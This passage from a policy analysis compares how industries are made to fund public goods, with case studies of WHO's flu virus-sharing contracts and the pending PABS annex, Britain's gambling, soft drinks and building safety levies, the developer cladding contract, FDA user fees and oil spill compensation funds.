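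A company might pay its invoice and still avoid the contract because the contract could cost it far more. Suppose a manufacturer promises to donate 10% of the 100 million doses it expects to make in a pandemic. If it could have sold those doses for $10 each, it would lose $100 million in revenue. The world has had four flu pandemics since 1918, or roughly one every 27 years, so the expected loss is a little under $4 million a year. That is more than five times the average contribution, and the company would lose the full $100 million in a single year. If it instead sold those doses to WHO at half price, the expected loss would still be nearly $2 million a year.

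The contract carries other risks that an invoice doesn't. A government might stop a factory from exporting vaccine until its own population has had enough, and the company would then have to deal with both that government and WHO. WHO can send the same invoice to 40 companies in a day, but it has to negotiate with each manufacturer over what the company will supply.

WHO's position can also be weakened if an organisation receives a virus before it signs. WHO describes an SMTA2 as a contract with an organisation that "has received" virus materials. By then, WHO can only threaten to withhold the next virus, and even that threat is hard to believe in an emergency, when people need the vaccine. The best time to insist on a signature is before any outbreak, when a delay of a few months would cause few or no deaths.

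In 2019, governments amended the Framework so that some indirect uses of virus materials also require an SMTA2, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2022). Without this change, a company might have avoided signing this contract by getting another laboratory to handle the virus.

Governments' own compliance has been uneven. In 2022, 57% of the countries that had human cases of animal flu shared their viruses with the network, down from 80% in 2021. The 2022 figure covers only seven countries, so each one accounts for 14 percentage points. Still, the companies' contributions depend on viruses that no country has a firm duty to provide.

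### When a company needs only the sequence

A virus's genetic sequence is the order of the chemical units in its genes. Laboratories can send it as a computer file, and a company can use the file to build the genes it needs for a vaccine without receiving a sample of the virus.

The Framework defines virus materials as physical things, including patients' specimens, viruses and the genetic material taken from them, and defines sequences separately. A company that works only from a sequence therefore does not have to sign an SMTA2. But WHO counts sequence information from the network as a use of the network in its questionnaire, so a flu manufacturer that relies on it may still owe the yearly payment. This is another reason payments could be nearly complete while contracts were not.

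In 2018 PHM argued that governments should treat a sequence the same way as the virus it came from. It wanted databases to make users accept the Framework's obligations before downloading, and to keep track of who they were. Such terms would close the gap in the rules, but a user can copy a sequence in seconds, and a company could get it from a colleague or a public database with no such terms. A physical virus is easier to control, because someone has to grow it, pack it and ship it to a laboratory equipped to handle it.

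The Cali Fund is an attempt to raise money from the use of genetic sequences without controlling access to them. Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty on conserving nature and sharing the benefits of its use, agreed on the fund's terms in 2024. The fund covers sequences from plants, animals and microbes, which companies use to develop products such as medicines, cosmetics and seeds. Under the terms, large companies that benefit from this data should contribute 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. These rates are indicative, and the decision that set them doesn't itself require companies to pay.

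The amounts can be large. A company with $10 billion in revenue and $1.5 billion in profit would owe $15 million on its profits or $10 million on its revenue. Even the smaller amount is more than a third of what all the flu manufacturers together owe WHO each year. The company could reasonably object that the charge applies to all its income, even if few of its products relied on sequence data.

But a company that ignores the Cali Fund's request for payment can still download the same sequences, so it has little reason to pay unless it cares about its reputation or fears a law. A government could make payment compulsory in its own country, since a statutory levy doesn't depend on anyone being able to withhold the data. The flu scheme's 97% collection rate is no guide to what the Cali Fund will raise, because flu manufacturers get more from WHO's network than files they could easily find elsewhere.

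### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

Governments are now trying to extend conditional access to other dangerous pathogens. They adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left its most disputed part, the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) annex, for later. Countries can't sign the treaty until they agree on the annex.

Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article that opposes the treaty, quotes the supply terms. In a pandemic, each "participating manufacturer" would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it made them. Manufacturers would donate at least 10% of production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. The target is nearly twice the share of flu vaccine that WHO has secured so far. The annex still has to define "participating manufacturer", and the definition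 matters as much as the percentage, because many companies will decline to participate if they can get the pathogens anyway.

Developing countries want standard contracts that settle these duties in advance. When talks resumed in September 2026, a Caribbean group said benefits should not depend on "ad hoc negotiations" during a pandemic (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Pakistan, speaking for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, rejected replacing the link between access and benefits with voluntary contributions and goodwill. The European Union opposes standard contracts, and its chief negotiator has criticised what he calls a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for another group of developing countries, replied that there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had committed to.

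The two sides also disagree about the system that would hold the data. African countries favour a "federated" model, in which regional centres keep control of pathogen data and a manufacturer must sign a binding contract with WHO before seeing any. The EU prefers what it calls a "hybrid" model.

The African proposal would correct a weakness in the flu scheme by requiring users to sign before they get access. It would work only if every centre followed the rule, because one public copy of a sequence would be enough for most manufacturers. It could also slow research in the first days of an outbreak, when scientists most need the data. Signing up companies and laboratories years ahead would avoid most of that delay, and standard terms would make this much easier.

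European countries, particularly those with large drug industries, have warned that compulsory benefit-sharing could discourage research, according to The Straits Times' *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026). The concern has some merit, because a company that has to give away a tenth of its output can expect to earn less from a successful vaccine and may decide that a risky project is no longer worthwhile. But it would face the same kind of cost under an individually negotiated contract that promised as many doses. A standard contract removes the chance to bargain for better terms than a competitor gets, but it would let a company know its obligations before it invested.

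The flu record gives some support to the developing countries' case. The Framework includes a standard contract form, but WHO still had to work out each manufacturer's obligations, and after more than a decade fewer than half of the vaccine and antiviral makers had signed. A standard form is therefore not enough if it leaves the quantities open. But a uniform 20% might drive away small manufacturers that can't afford to donate half of that. Setting percentages by company size would keep the terms standard and leave much less to negotiate.

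Countries are also making their own duties conditional. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, published by the campaign group Third World Network, Ramakrishnan (2026) reports that some governments want countries to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen. Others want to assess the risk first, for instance when scientists find a virus in a remote area that poses no immediate danger to people. One delegate from a developing country told the group that developing countries would not accept a duty to share samples and sequences while developed countries rejected access contracts and benefits in the early stages of an outbreak.

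South Africa's representative said in May 2026 that "a hollow annex is worse than no annex". This is a reasonable view for a country with viruses to offer, because a treaty that obliged it to share them but let companies decide what to give back would take away the leverage that produced the flu framework. But a long delay is also risky for everyone else, since a new pathogen could arrive before there is an agreed system for sharing samples or doses.

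A contract can bind a manufacturer even if its country isn't party to the Pandemic Agreement. The United States says it left WHO in January 2026, so the agreement is unlikely to bind it, but an American manufacturer could still sign a contract with WHO if it wanted materials it couldn't get elsewhere. How many would sign depends on how much useful data and material American laboratories can gather without the network.

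The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that negotiators described significant progress, including on how companies would share benefits within a legally binding system. They plan three more rounds between January and March 2027. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) says they are aiming to have the text ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, a year after the original deadline. Even if they succeed, 60 countries must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chaired an independent panel on pandemic preparedness, said in May 2026 that this could be two to three years away.

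## Replacing donations with a levy

A flu vaccine maker needs WHO's laboratories, but a betting company needs nothing from a clinic that treats gambling addiction, so the clinic can't make the company pay by threatening to withhold its services. The company will pay only out of goodwill or because the law requires it. Britain has tried both approaches with gambling harm, sugar and unsafe cladding.

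### What gambling companies gave

Until April 2025, a gambling company's licence required it to donate each year to the research, prevention or treatment of gambling harm, but the company chose the amount and could comply by giving very little. The Gambling Commission, which licenses operators in Great Britain, had no power to set an amount, according to the UK government's *Consultation on the structure, distribution and governance of the statutory levy*. Parliament gave the government the power to charge a levy in 2005, but no government used it for almost two decades.

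Most of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that commissioned treatment, research and public campaigns. At one point its income fell short of the £10 million a year needed for the national gambling strategy. Donations rose significantly after ministers warned they would consider a mandatory levy, according to Racing Post's *Industry makes significant increase in donations to GambleAware*.

In July 2019, after meetings with the culture secretary, five large operators promised to raise their contributions from 0.1% to 1% of gross gambling yield (customers' stakes minus their winnings) over four years. The five, which became four through mergers, also committed £100 million for treatment by 2024. According to an industry account published by PoliticsHome, they exceeded that commitment by £22.5 million. Donations from all operators rose from about £10 million in 2019 to about £50 million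 in 2023.

This is a good result for an unenforceable promise, but nearly all the money came from four companies. In the year to March 2023 they gave £42.9 million of GambleAware's £46.5 million, according to SBC News' *GambleAware* (2023), and two of them, Flutter and Entain, gave 68% of the total. The following year the four gave £46.6 million of the £49.5 million GambleAware received, and all the other operators together gave £2.9 million. Some sent money elsewhere, but by the industry's account, donations from outside the four still came to only around £10 million a year, less than a quarter of what the four gave.

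Larger donations would still have been unpredictable, and some potential recipients would still not have wanted them. When the four operators' commitment ended in March 2024, GambleAware didn't know how much it would get in the next year. NHS England, which runs the health service, had been taking £1.2 million a year for specialist clinics but stopped in April 2022 because the industry gave the money voluntarily. GambleAware insisted that donors had no influence over its work, but the government found that people suspected they did and trusted the services less as a result.

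### The gambling levy's first year

The levy took effect in April 2025. Each licence holder pays a percentage of its previous year's yield, or the nearest equivalent. The rates below come from the UK's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024).

| Type of licence | Rate |
|---|---|
| Online operators and gambling software suppliers | 1.1% |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
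| Bingo halls, adult gaming centres and on-course bookmakers | 0.2% |
| Family entertainment centres, pool betting, machine suppliers and charity lotteries | 0.1% |

The government had expected the levy to raise £90 million to £100 million a year. It raised just under £120 million in its first year, subject to final checks, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). A minister told Parliament that about 83% of this came from online and other remote operators (Parallel Parliament, *Gambling*, 2025).

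Most of the increase seems to have come from companies that had given little before. If the four largest operators' £46.6 million was 1% of their yield, they had a yield of about £4.7 billion and would owe about £51 million at the levy's top rate. The other £69 million must have come from other companies or from growth in the market. The four also own betting shops, which pay the lower rate, so the other companies' share may be larger.

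The levy looks less impressive compared with what the industry had offered. The trade body for betting and gaming companies, whose members made up 90% of the industry, had proposed that all its online members give 1% and its casinos 0.4%. The levy's online receipts imply a base of about £9 billion, so 1% from 90% of that base would have raised about £81 million, plus a few million from casinos. The levy raised perhaps £35 million a year more than members would have given if they had all kept this promise. But members would have faced no penalty for giving less, and NHS England would probably still have refused the money.

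A company that doesn't pay the levy can lose its licence, according to Public Gaming's *First statutory gambling levy invoices to be issued by UKGC this September*. The Gambling Commission sends invoices each September, and payment is due by 1 October.

Public bodies now decide how to spend the money. Half goes to treatment, through NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh governments, and 30% goes to prevention. Most of the remaining 20% goes to UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder. The Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID), part of the health department, is responsible for the prevention money in England. Its first awards totalled £25.4 million, according to SBC News (2026). OHID had named 40 charities and other groups for the fund by November 2026, according to *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund* (Tupikova, 2026).

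The change of funder put existing services at some risk, because operators paid their first invoices in October 2025 but charities in England could not draw on the new prevention grants until April 2026. GamCare, the largest treatment charity, built up a £16 million reserve to protect its services during the change, according to SBC News' *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition* (2026). A smaller charity may not be able to build such a reserve, so a government replacing donations needs to make the old and new funding overlap.

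It is too early to know whether the extra money has reduced gambling harm. The government acknowledged that it lacked the evidence to calculate how much funding services needed, and based its target on the cost of similar work in other areas of health.

### Sugar: two policies over the same years

Britain introduced a voluntary sugar-reduction programme for food and a compulsory levy on soft drinks. Public Health England, then the government's public-health agency, asked food companies to cut the sugar in products such as biscuits, cereals and yogurts by 20% between 2015 and 2020. It published their progress, but they faced no penalty for missing the target. The government announced the Soft Drinks Industry Levy in 2016 and began charging it in April 2018.

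OHID's final 2022 report on the food programme found that manufacturers and retailers had cut average sugar content by 3.5%, less than a fifth of the target. Over the same five years, the sugar content of drinks covered by the levy fell by about 46%.

Later figures suggest that the reduction in drinks lasted. Between 2015 and 2024, the total sugar sold in these drinks fell by 39.8% while the volume sold rose by 13.5%, according to Action on Sugar's *New statistics reveal significant sugar reduction*, a campaign group's summary of OHID data. Together these figures give the change in sugar per litre:

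(1 − 0.398) / (1 + 0.135) = 0.53, a fall of 47%

Part of the fall came from new recipes and part from customers choosing drinks with less sugar. Drinks companies as a group sold more than before, so the levy didn't shrink their market.

The levy gave companies a reason to change their recipes because the charge depends on how much sugar a drink contains, not on its price. Until April 2026, the rates were 19.4p a litre for drinks with 5 to 8 grams of sugar per 100 ml and 25.9p for those with more, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Assessing recent changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2026).

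| Sugar per 100 ml | Charge per litre | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 g | 25.9p | £25.9 million |
| 7.9 g | 19.4p | £19.4 million |
| 5 g | 19.4p | £19.4 million |
| 4.9 g | None | None |
| 3 g | None | None |

Going from 5 grams to 4.9 saves the company £19.4 million, which gives it a strong reason to remove that tenth of a gram. A 10% tax on the price of all sugary drinks would give it no such reason, because it would pay the same tax on a drink with 5 grams of sugar as on one with 10. The two years between the announcement and the first charge also gave companies time to test new recipes.

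But a company gains nothing under the levy by cutting a drink from 4.9 grams of sugar to 3, and one with a 10-gram drink may decide that halving the sugar would lose too many customers. Coca-Cola, for example, kept the recipe for its original drink. A charge on every gram would avoid these thresholds, but a company with a 5.5-gram drink would then gain much less from a small cut.

Sugar is easier to remove from drinks than from many foods. A drinks company can replace it with water and a sweetener, and many already sold diet versions. Sugar gives a biscuit or a chocolate bar much of its bulk and texture, so removing half of it changes the product far more. Within the voluntary programme, sugar fell by around 14% in yogurts and breakfast cereals but hardly changed in chocolate. It also fell substantially in milk-based drinks, which were exempt from the levy but had voluntary targets. So part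 of the gap between 3.5% and 46% is probably due to how easily each product can be reformulated. But the milk-drink companies knew they could lose their exemption, so their progress isn't clear evidence for a purely voluntary approach.

A levy that changes behaviour raises less money. The government originally expected the Soft Drinks Industry Levy to raise £520 million in its first year. Receipts for April to November 2025 were £260 million, according to HMRC's *Soft Drinks Industry Levy statistics commentary 2026* (2026). Those months include three of the year's four payment dates, so a full year would bring in about £350 million, a third less than the original forecast. This is good for anyone who wanted less sugar in drinks, but it would be a serious problem for a service that relied on the full £520 million.

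The effect on children's health is less clear. According to the UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, 22.2% of children aged 10 to 11 in England have obesity. Among children starting school, obesity is at its highest since measurements began in 2006, apart from a peak during the pandemic. Obesity might have been worse without the levy, but less sugar in drinks has not been enough to reverse it.

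### Cladding: from a pledge to a contract

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, spread up the building's combustible cladding and killed 72 people. Inspectors found dangerous cladding on many other buildings, and flat owners faced repair bills they couldn't afford. In 2022 ministers persuaded England's largest housebuilders to pledge to fix serious fire-safety defects in blocks over 11 metres high that they had built or refurbished in the previous 30 years.

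The government could not enforce the pledge, so in January 2023 it published a contract and gave developers six weeks to sign. It also prepared regulations for those that refused, and these took effect that July. An eligible developer that stayed outside the scheme could not carry out major developments or get the building-control approvals it needed. By the deadline 39 developers had signed, and 53 have now signed, according to the UK government's *Developer remediation contract data release 30 April 2026* (2026).

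A housebuilder that can't build has no business, so this threat was far stronger than WHO's threat to withhold a virus sample. Stopping a large company from building would also have meant fewer new homes for the country, but few developers seem to have wanted to find out whether the government would do it. The contract followed so soon after the pledge that we can't tell how many repairs the pledge alone would have produced.

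Ministers also asked cladding and insulation makers for money in 2022, but the talks led to no equivalent agreement. A manufacturer doesn't need planning permission or building-control approval to sell its products, so the threat that worked on developers would have had much less effect. This left developers paying for some defects they could reasonably blame on their suppliers.

The repairs have been slow. In November 2024 the National Audit Office, which examines government spending, reported that work had finished on about a third of the buildings in the government's programmes and had not begun on about half. It put the likely total cost at £16.6 billion. In May 2026 the housing ministry (MHCLG) was tracking 4,411 buildings with unsafe cladding, an estimated 61% to 76% of all those it expected to need repair, according to its *Building Safety Remediation* (2026). That implies a total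 of about 5,800 to 7,200, so about 1,400 to 2,800 buildings had not yet entered the programmes. Two updates later, MHCLG reported that councils had taken or begun enforcement action over 921 buildings by late July, 15 more than a month earlier.

The contract has two visible weaknesses. The first is that even a well-written contract is of little use against a company with no money. One developer has gone into administration, and the published figures leave it out. The second is that the government combines the results of 12 developers with five or fewer buildings each into a single row, so that nobody can identify the dangerous blocks. This is sensible, but customers can't see which of these companies is behind.

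### The Building Safety Levy

No contract can make a developer repair its old buildings if it is bankrupt or no longer exists. To help pay for those repairs, England has charged a Building Safety Levy on most new housing since 1 October 2026. The government wants the levy to raise about £3.4 billion over ten years, according to CMS's *The Building Safety Levy*. That is about a fifth of the estimated £16.6 billion repair cost, so developers fixing their own buildings, building owners and taxpayers still have to cover most of it.

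The charge depends on floor area, location and whether the land was previously developed. Fix Radio's *Building safety levy pushed back a year* gives a range from £6.35 per square metre on previously developed land in County Durham to £98.01 on undeveloped land in Westminster. For 90 square metres of chargeable space, a developer would pay about £570 at the Durham rate and £8,800 at the Westminster rate. The rates vary with local house prices because a developer can afford more where homes sell for more.

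The levy applies regardless of fault. A housebuilder founded in 2024 has never put dangerous cladding on a tower, but it pays the same rate as one that did. A developer that has already spent millions under the contract also pays the levy on its next project. Both could call this unfair, but a charge based on past fault would collect nothing from companies that have closed, leaving no one to pay to fix their buildings.

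The year's delay from October 2025 gave councils and developers more time to prepare, but it also pushed back revenue of £340 million a year. Developers could avoid the charge by applying for building-control approval before October 2026, so receipts will probably start slowly.

### Can a body stay independent of the industry that funds it?

GambleAware's critics worried that a charity would be lenient with the companies that supported it. A compulsory payment removes a donor's power to stop giving, but an industry can still gain influence if the recipient has to negotiate for the money. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States, has had this problem for more than 30 years.

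Before 1992 the FDA had a long backlog of drug applications. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act let it charge companies for reviews, and in return it agreed to performance targets, mostly deadlines. According to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, an application with clinical data cost $4.68 million in the 2026 financial year, and companies also paid a yearly programme fee of $442,213. The FDA reported that drug fees brought in $1.458 billion in 2025.

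The agency as a whole has become more dependent on industry money. Its budget grew from $6.05 billion in 2021 to $7.07 billion in 2026. Public funding rose by about 2% over those years and fee income by more than 30%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). Fees, including those on medical devices and other products, supplied nearly all of the increase and now make up a little over half of the budget.

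Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, and the current law expires on 30 September 2027. The biotechnology trade association BIO (2026) notes that the FDA loses its authority to collect the fees if the law lapses. The FDA negotiates each renewal with the industry before Congress votes, so both sides know that failure would threaten thousands of jobs. In 2025 the fees and the public money for drug review supported the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff.

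The latest deal took 127 negotiating sessions (Orelli, 2026, *BIO 2026*). Patient and consumer groups had separate meetings with the agency. The seventh, in May 2026, lasted half an hour and confirmed that the talks with industry had ended (FDA, 2026). The public could comment on the proposed deal until 16 October, and the FDA must send it to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. By then it will be hard to change much without reopening a bargain that took over a year. The number of meetings alone doesn't measure influence, since many dealt with technical matters and patients often want faster reviews too.

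One dispute better shows what industry can win. The Trump administration wanted companies to run more of their first human trials in the United States, and the talks began with a $10 million penalty for going abroad. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reports that by April negotiators had replaced it with a $2 million fee cut for staying. That draft cut the incentive by four-fifths and turned a cost to companies into a saving. According to Eglovitch's *PDUFA VIII* (2026), industry representatives also questioned why the programme's payroll spending had risen in a year of staff cuts. Companies can reasonably ask how the agency spends their fees, but this gives them a say over staffing that most regulated companies don't have.

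The fees did make reviews faster. Congress's audit office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. BIO credits the system with largely ending the "drug lag", the delay before Americans could get medicines already on sale elsewhere. Much of the improvement came from hiring more reviewers, which Congress could have paid for from taxes. The faster reviews are therefore good evidence that more funding helps, but weaker evidence that it had to come from industry.

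The evidence on safety is more worrying but contested. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. A rushed reviewer could well miss something, but the FDA disputed their data. Even if the finding is right, it is mainly evidence against tight deadlines, which a regulator funded by taxes could also set. Industry did have more opportunity to ask for them here, because they were a condition of the fees.

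A clearer fault in the spending rules was that, until 2002, the FDA could not use drug fees to monitor the safety of medicines already on the market. Companies paid for faster approvals, while safety monitoring after approval had to compete for public money.

Two safeguards reduce the danger. A company pays the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the agency keeps the money even if it rejects the drug. The FDA also carried $414 million in drug fees into 2026, enough for more than three and a half months at the previous year's rate of spending, which gives it some protection if a renewal is late.

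According to the American Action Forum, a policy institute, a "trigger" in the law is supposed to stop Congress from using the fees to replace public money. The FDA can collect the fees only if public spending stays above a minimum. When the public budget is tight, the agency may have to cut work that fees don't support to keep drug-review spending above that minimum. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers* reports that FDA employees feared a House spending bill for 2026 would force such cuts.

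Britain's gambling levy avoids most of this bargaining. The government sets the rates and decides how to divide the money, and has promised a review by 2030. Operators can lobby ministers, but clinics don't have to agree their targets with betting companies to keep their funding.

### Writing the levy

The organiser of a levy first needs to choose its base, meaning whatever the charge applies to. If the organiser wants steady income, the base should be easy to measure and hard to shrink. Gambling yield works well because operators already report it to the regulator. A charge on profit would raise nothing from a company that makes losses, as some AI developers do. If the organiser wants to change behaviour, the base should be the harmful thing itself, such as sugar, and the organiser should expect income to fall.

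A levy charged on the wrong basis can discourage something useful. Propertymark's *Building Safety Levy will start from 1 October 2026* explains that the estate agents' body wanted a charge on floor area because a charge per home would encourage builders to build fewer homes. Under the present rule, which uses floor area, a builder pays the same for twelve small flats as for six large houses with the same total floor area. A charge of £3,000 per home would cost the builder £36,000 for the flats and £18,000 for the houses.

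A levy's rate needs testing against real accounts before it becomes law. The Gambling Commission found that the government's first proposal would raise only about £84 million, so ministers increased the rates. The levy then raised £20 million more than the top of their target range. A percentage levy grows with the industry, unlike the flu manufacturers' fixed total. A charge in pence per litre loses value with inflation. The drinks levy's rates stayed the same from 2018 until the government announced yearly increases in its 2024 budget, according to BMJ Group's *Changes to UK soft drinks tax are a missed opportunity*.

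Exemptions protect companies that would struggle to pay, but they also give others a reason to restructure so that they qualify. The government first proposed to exempt gambling operators with a yield below £500,000. If the charge had applied to the whole yield of any company above that threshold, an online operator just over it would have owed £5,000, which it could have avoided by splitting into two companies. The final rule exempts only bills of £10 or less. This closes the loophole, but an online operator with a yield of £1,000 now owes £11, which is probably less than it costs to collect. Exempting bills under £100 would have cut most of that waste without making it worthwhile to split a company.

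Some exemptions serve another public aim. The Building Safety Levy exempts affordable housing, care homes and hospitals, and halves the rate on previously developed land, according to West Northamptonshire Council's *Building Safety Levy*. These choices are defensible, but each one raises rates for everyone else or leaves less money for repairs. An exemption can also outlast its purpose. Milk-based drinks will lose their exemption from the soft drinks levy in January 2028, nearly ten years after that levy began.

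Earmarking reserves the money for a stated purpose, so a finance minister can't spend it on something else. It also makes a charge easier to defend to the people who pay it. The gambling levy is earmarked, but the drinks levy is a tax whose receipts go to the Treasury. Even with earmarking, a government can still cut the service's ordinary budget, as with the flu contributions, so the law needs to protect that budget too. If treatment clinics run short while researchers can't find enough good projects, Britain's fixed division of 50%, 30% and 20% will also misdirect money until somebody changes it.

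The best collector is usually a body that companies already have to deal with and that can deny them something they need. The Gambling Commission already has gambling companies' returns and controls their licences. If a company corrects its figures after the invoice, the Commission normally adjusts the next year's bill instead of reopening the old one, which keeps disputes small. For the Building Safety Levy, councils collect the money and keep enough to cover their costs, according to the UK government's *Building Safety Levy*. Councils already handle building applications, and a developer has to pay before anyone moves in or before it gets its completion certificate. But many councils had to learn a new system at once, which was one reason the levy was delayed by a year.

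A body that collects money from an industry should have as little to gain as possible from the amount it collects. The Gambling Commission receives a small part of the levy for research, on terms the government sets, but it has indicated that it would not fund that research with settlements from companies that break the rules. If it did, a company could accuse it of bringing a case to pay for its own projects, and that would be hard to disprove.

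## Pooling the cost of accidents

A yearly levy suits a treatment clinic, which needs roughly the same income every year. An accident fund may need very little for ten years and then hundreds of millions of pounds, often because the firm responsible can't pay. American nuclear power companies and companies that receive oil by sea deal with this by sharing the cost of one another's accidents. In both industries, a bad accident can also hurt firms that had nothing to do with it. By May 2012, after the Fukushima meltdowns of 2011, every reactor in Japan had stopped, including those owned by other companies.

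### Tankers: a contract before the treaty

In March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall with about 119,000 tonnes of crude oil, which polluted British and French coasts. Governments began negotiating a treaty on who should pay for such spills, but the industry's own contract took effect first.

Under the Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement Concerning Liability for Oil Pollution (TOVALOP), which began in 1969, a tanker owner promised to clean up after a spill or repay a government that did. Most owners insured this promise through protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, insurers owned by their shipowner members. In 1971 oil companies added a second contract, CRISTAL, to pay for damage above the tanker owner's limit.

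The owner's original limit was $100 per ton of the ship's registered size, up to $10 million, and the two schemes together paid up to $30 million. If a 50,000-ton tanker caused $12 million of eligible damage, the owner's insurer would pay $5 million and CRISTAL the other $7 million.

By 1977 TOVALOP covered 98% of the tanker fleet outside the communist countries, according to *TOVALOP/CRISTAL. where we are and where we are going* (1977), a conference paper from the federation that ran it. Few voluntary schemes come close to that coverage. A likely reason is that CRISTAL paid only if the tanker was in TOVALOP, so an oil company that hired a tanker outside TOVALOP risked losing its own cover. Charter contracts came to require TOVALOP membership, and an owner who stayed out would have lost customers to save a modest insurance premium. The oil companies also owned many tankers and had good reason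 to prefer one worldwide scheme to a different liability law in every coastal country.

The contracts gave victims less security than a law would have. The 1994 version of CRISTAL's *Contract Regarding A Supplement To Tanker Liability For Oil Pollution* created obligations only between CRISTAL and its member companies. A fisherman with ruined nets could apply for compensation but had no right under the contract to demand it.

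Both schemes ended on 20 February 1997. Governments had been ratifying the treaties that replaced them, and a revised liability convention with much higher limits had taken effect in May 1996. Oil & Gas Journal's *Hole appears in tanker spill cover* (1997) reported that owners thought the voluntary agreements were no longer needed or cost-effective, though an insurance firm warned that nobody was sure what would happen next. The Swedish Club's *Rule 33 Membership of ITOPF* explains that victims then had to rely on the treaties. In countries that had not ratified them, victims had no equivalent cover unless national law provided it. Ending the schemes was hard on those victims, but continuing them would have let governments keep the protection without ratifying.

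ITOPF, the federation that ran TOVALOP, survived. UK P&I Club (1996) told shipowners that they would still have access to ITOPF's technical staff, who attend oil spills anywhere in the world.

### A bill for each tonne of oil

Under the present treaties, the tanker's owner pays first, usually whether or not anyone was at fault, up to a limit based on the ship's size. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) then pay for damage above that limit. Governments run the Funds and oil receivers finance them. According to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the main fund has 123 member states, and the Funds have paid £823 million in compensation since 1978. Up to about $1 billion is available per incident in the 34 states that also belong to a supplementary fund.

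Any company or public body in a member state that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude and heavy fuel oil by sea in a year has to contribute. The governments decide how much to raise, and the Funds divide it by the tonnes received:

Charge per tonne = amount to be raised / tonnes received in all member states

For example, the general fund needed £8 million by March 2026, and contributors had received 1,445,223,684 tonnes in 2024, so the levy was £0.0055 per tonne. Large spills have separate accounts. The table applies the rates from IOPC Funds (2025) to a company that received 10 million tonnes in each of the relevant years.

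| Account | Year of oil receipts | Pence per tonne | Company's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| General fund | 2024 | 0.55 | £55,355 |
| Bow Jubail spill, Netherlands, 2018 | 2017 | 0.42 | £42,006 |
| Princess Empress spill, Philippines, 2023 | 2022 | 0.35 | £34,586 |
| Marine Honour spill, Singapore, 2024 | 2023 | 1.04 | £104,126 |
| Total | | 2.36 | £236,073 |

If oil cost £400 a tonne, the bill would add about 0.006% to the price. The bill can be much larger after a disaster. The Prestige sank off Spain in 2002, and the first levy for that spill alone would have cost the same company £552,000.

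A company's share of the bill for a large spill depends on how much oil it received in the year before the spill, so it can't reduce that share by importing less afterwards. The Funds also return what they don't use. They raised £118 million for the 1999 Erika spill off France and later gave back £51.2 million. Contributors therefore have less reason to worry about being overcharged, though some waited more than ten years for the refund.

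Companies pay nearly all of what the main fund bills them. By October 2025 it had billed about £745.1 million since it began in 1996 and was still owed £3.1 million, or 0.42% of the total, according to IOPC Funds' *Rapport sur les contributions* (2025). The unpaid share was similar in 2020, at 0.39% (IOPC Funds, 2020).

Two companies, one in Iran and one in Venezuela, owe about three-quarters of the unpaid money. The Iranian company tried to pay in May 2023, but banking sanctions blocked the transfer, and the fund has stopped charging it interest. Lloyd's List's *Sanctions stopping Iran paying into oil spill fund* reports that Iran has asked for leniency for countries in this position. Higher interest or a bigger fine would not help the fund collect a debt when sanctions block the payment.

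The 0.42% figure slightly understates the shortfall. In 2017 the fund wrote off £826,497 in contributions and interest from two Russian companies after errors in the reports of their oil. The figure also appears to leave out £769,848 in bills based on estimates. Adding both would raise the shortfall to about 0.6%, which is still very low. A treaty obliges each government to make its companies pay the oil fund, but the flu vaccine makers pay almost as fully without one.

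### Governments that don't report

The Funds can't send an accurate bill until a government reports who received oil and how much. IOPC Funds' *Unreported Contributing Oil* (2026) lists 30 members with reports missing at the end of 2025. The Dominican Republic had sent no reports for 26 years, and Syria had sent none for 16.

The countries that have not reported probably account for little of the oil. By October 2025, the reports received covered an estimated 97% of the oil expected for 2024, compared with 91% at about the same point a year earlier, according to IOPC Funds' *Submission of Oil Reports* (2025). More than half of the members that had yet to report were likely to report no oil. But because the total to be raised is fixed, companies in other countries have to cover any amount that goes unbilled.

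In March 2025 the fund tried sending six countries bills based on estimates of their oil. Panama then sent its missing reports, and the fund replaced the estimate with accurate bills. The other five neither reported nor paid, and the Dominican Republic's estimated bill alone came to £402,794.

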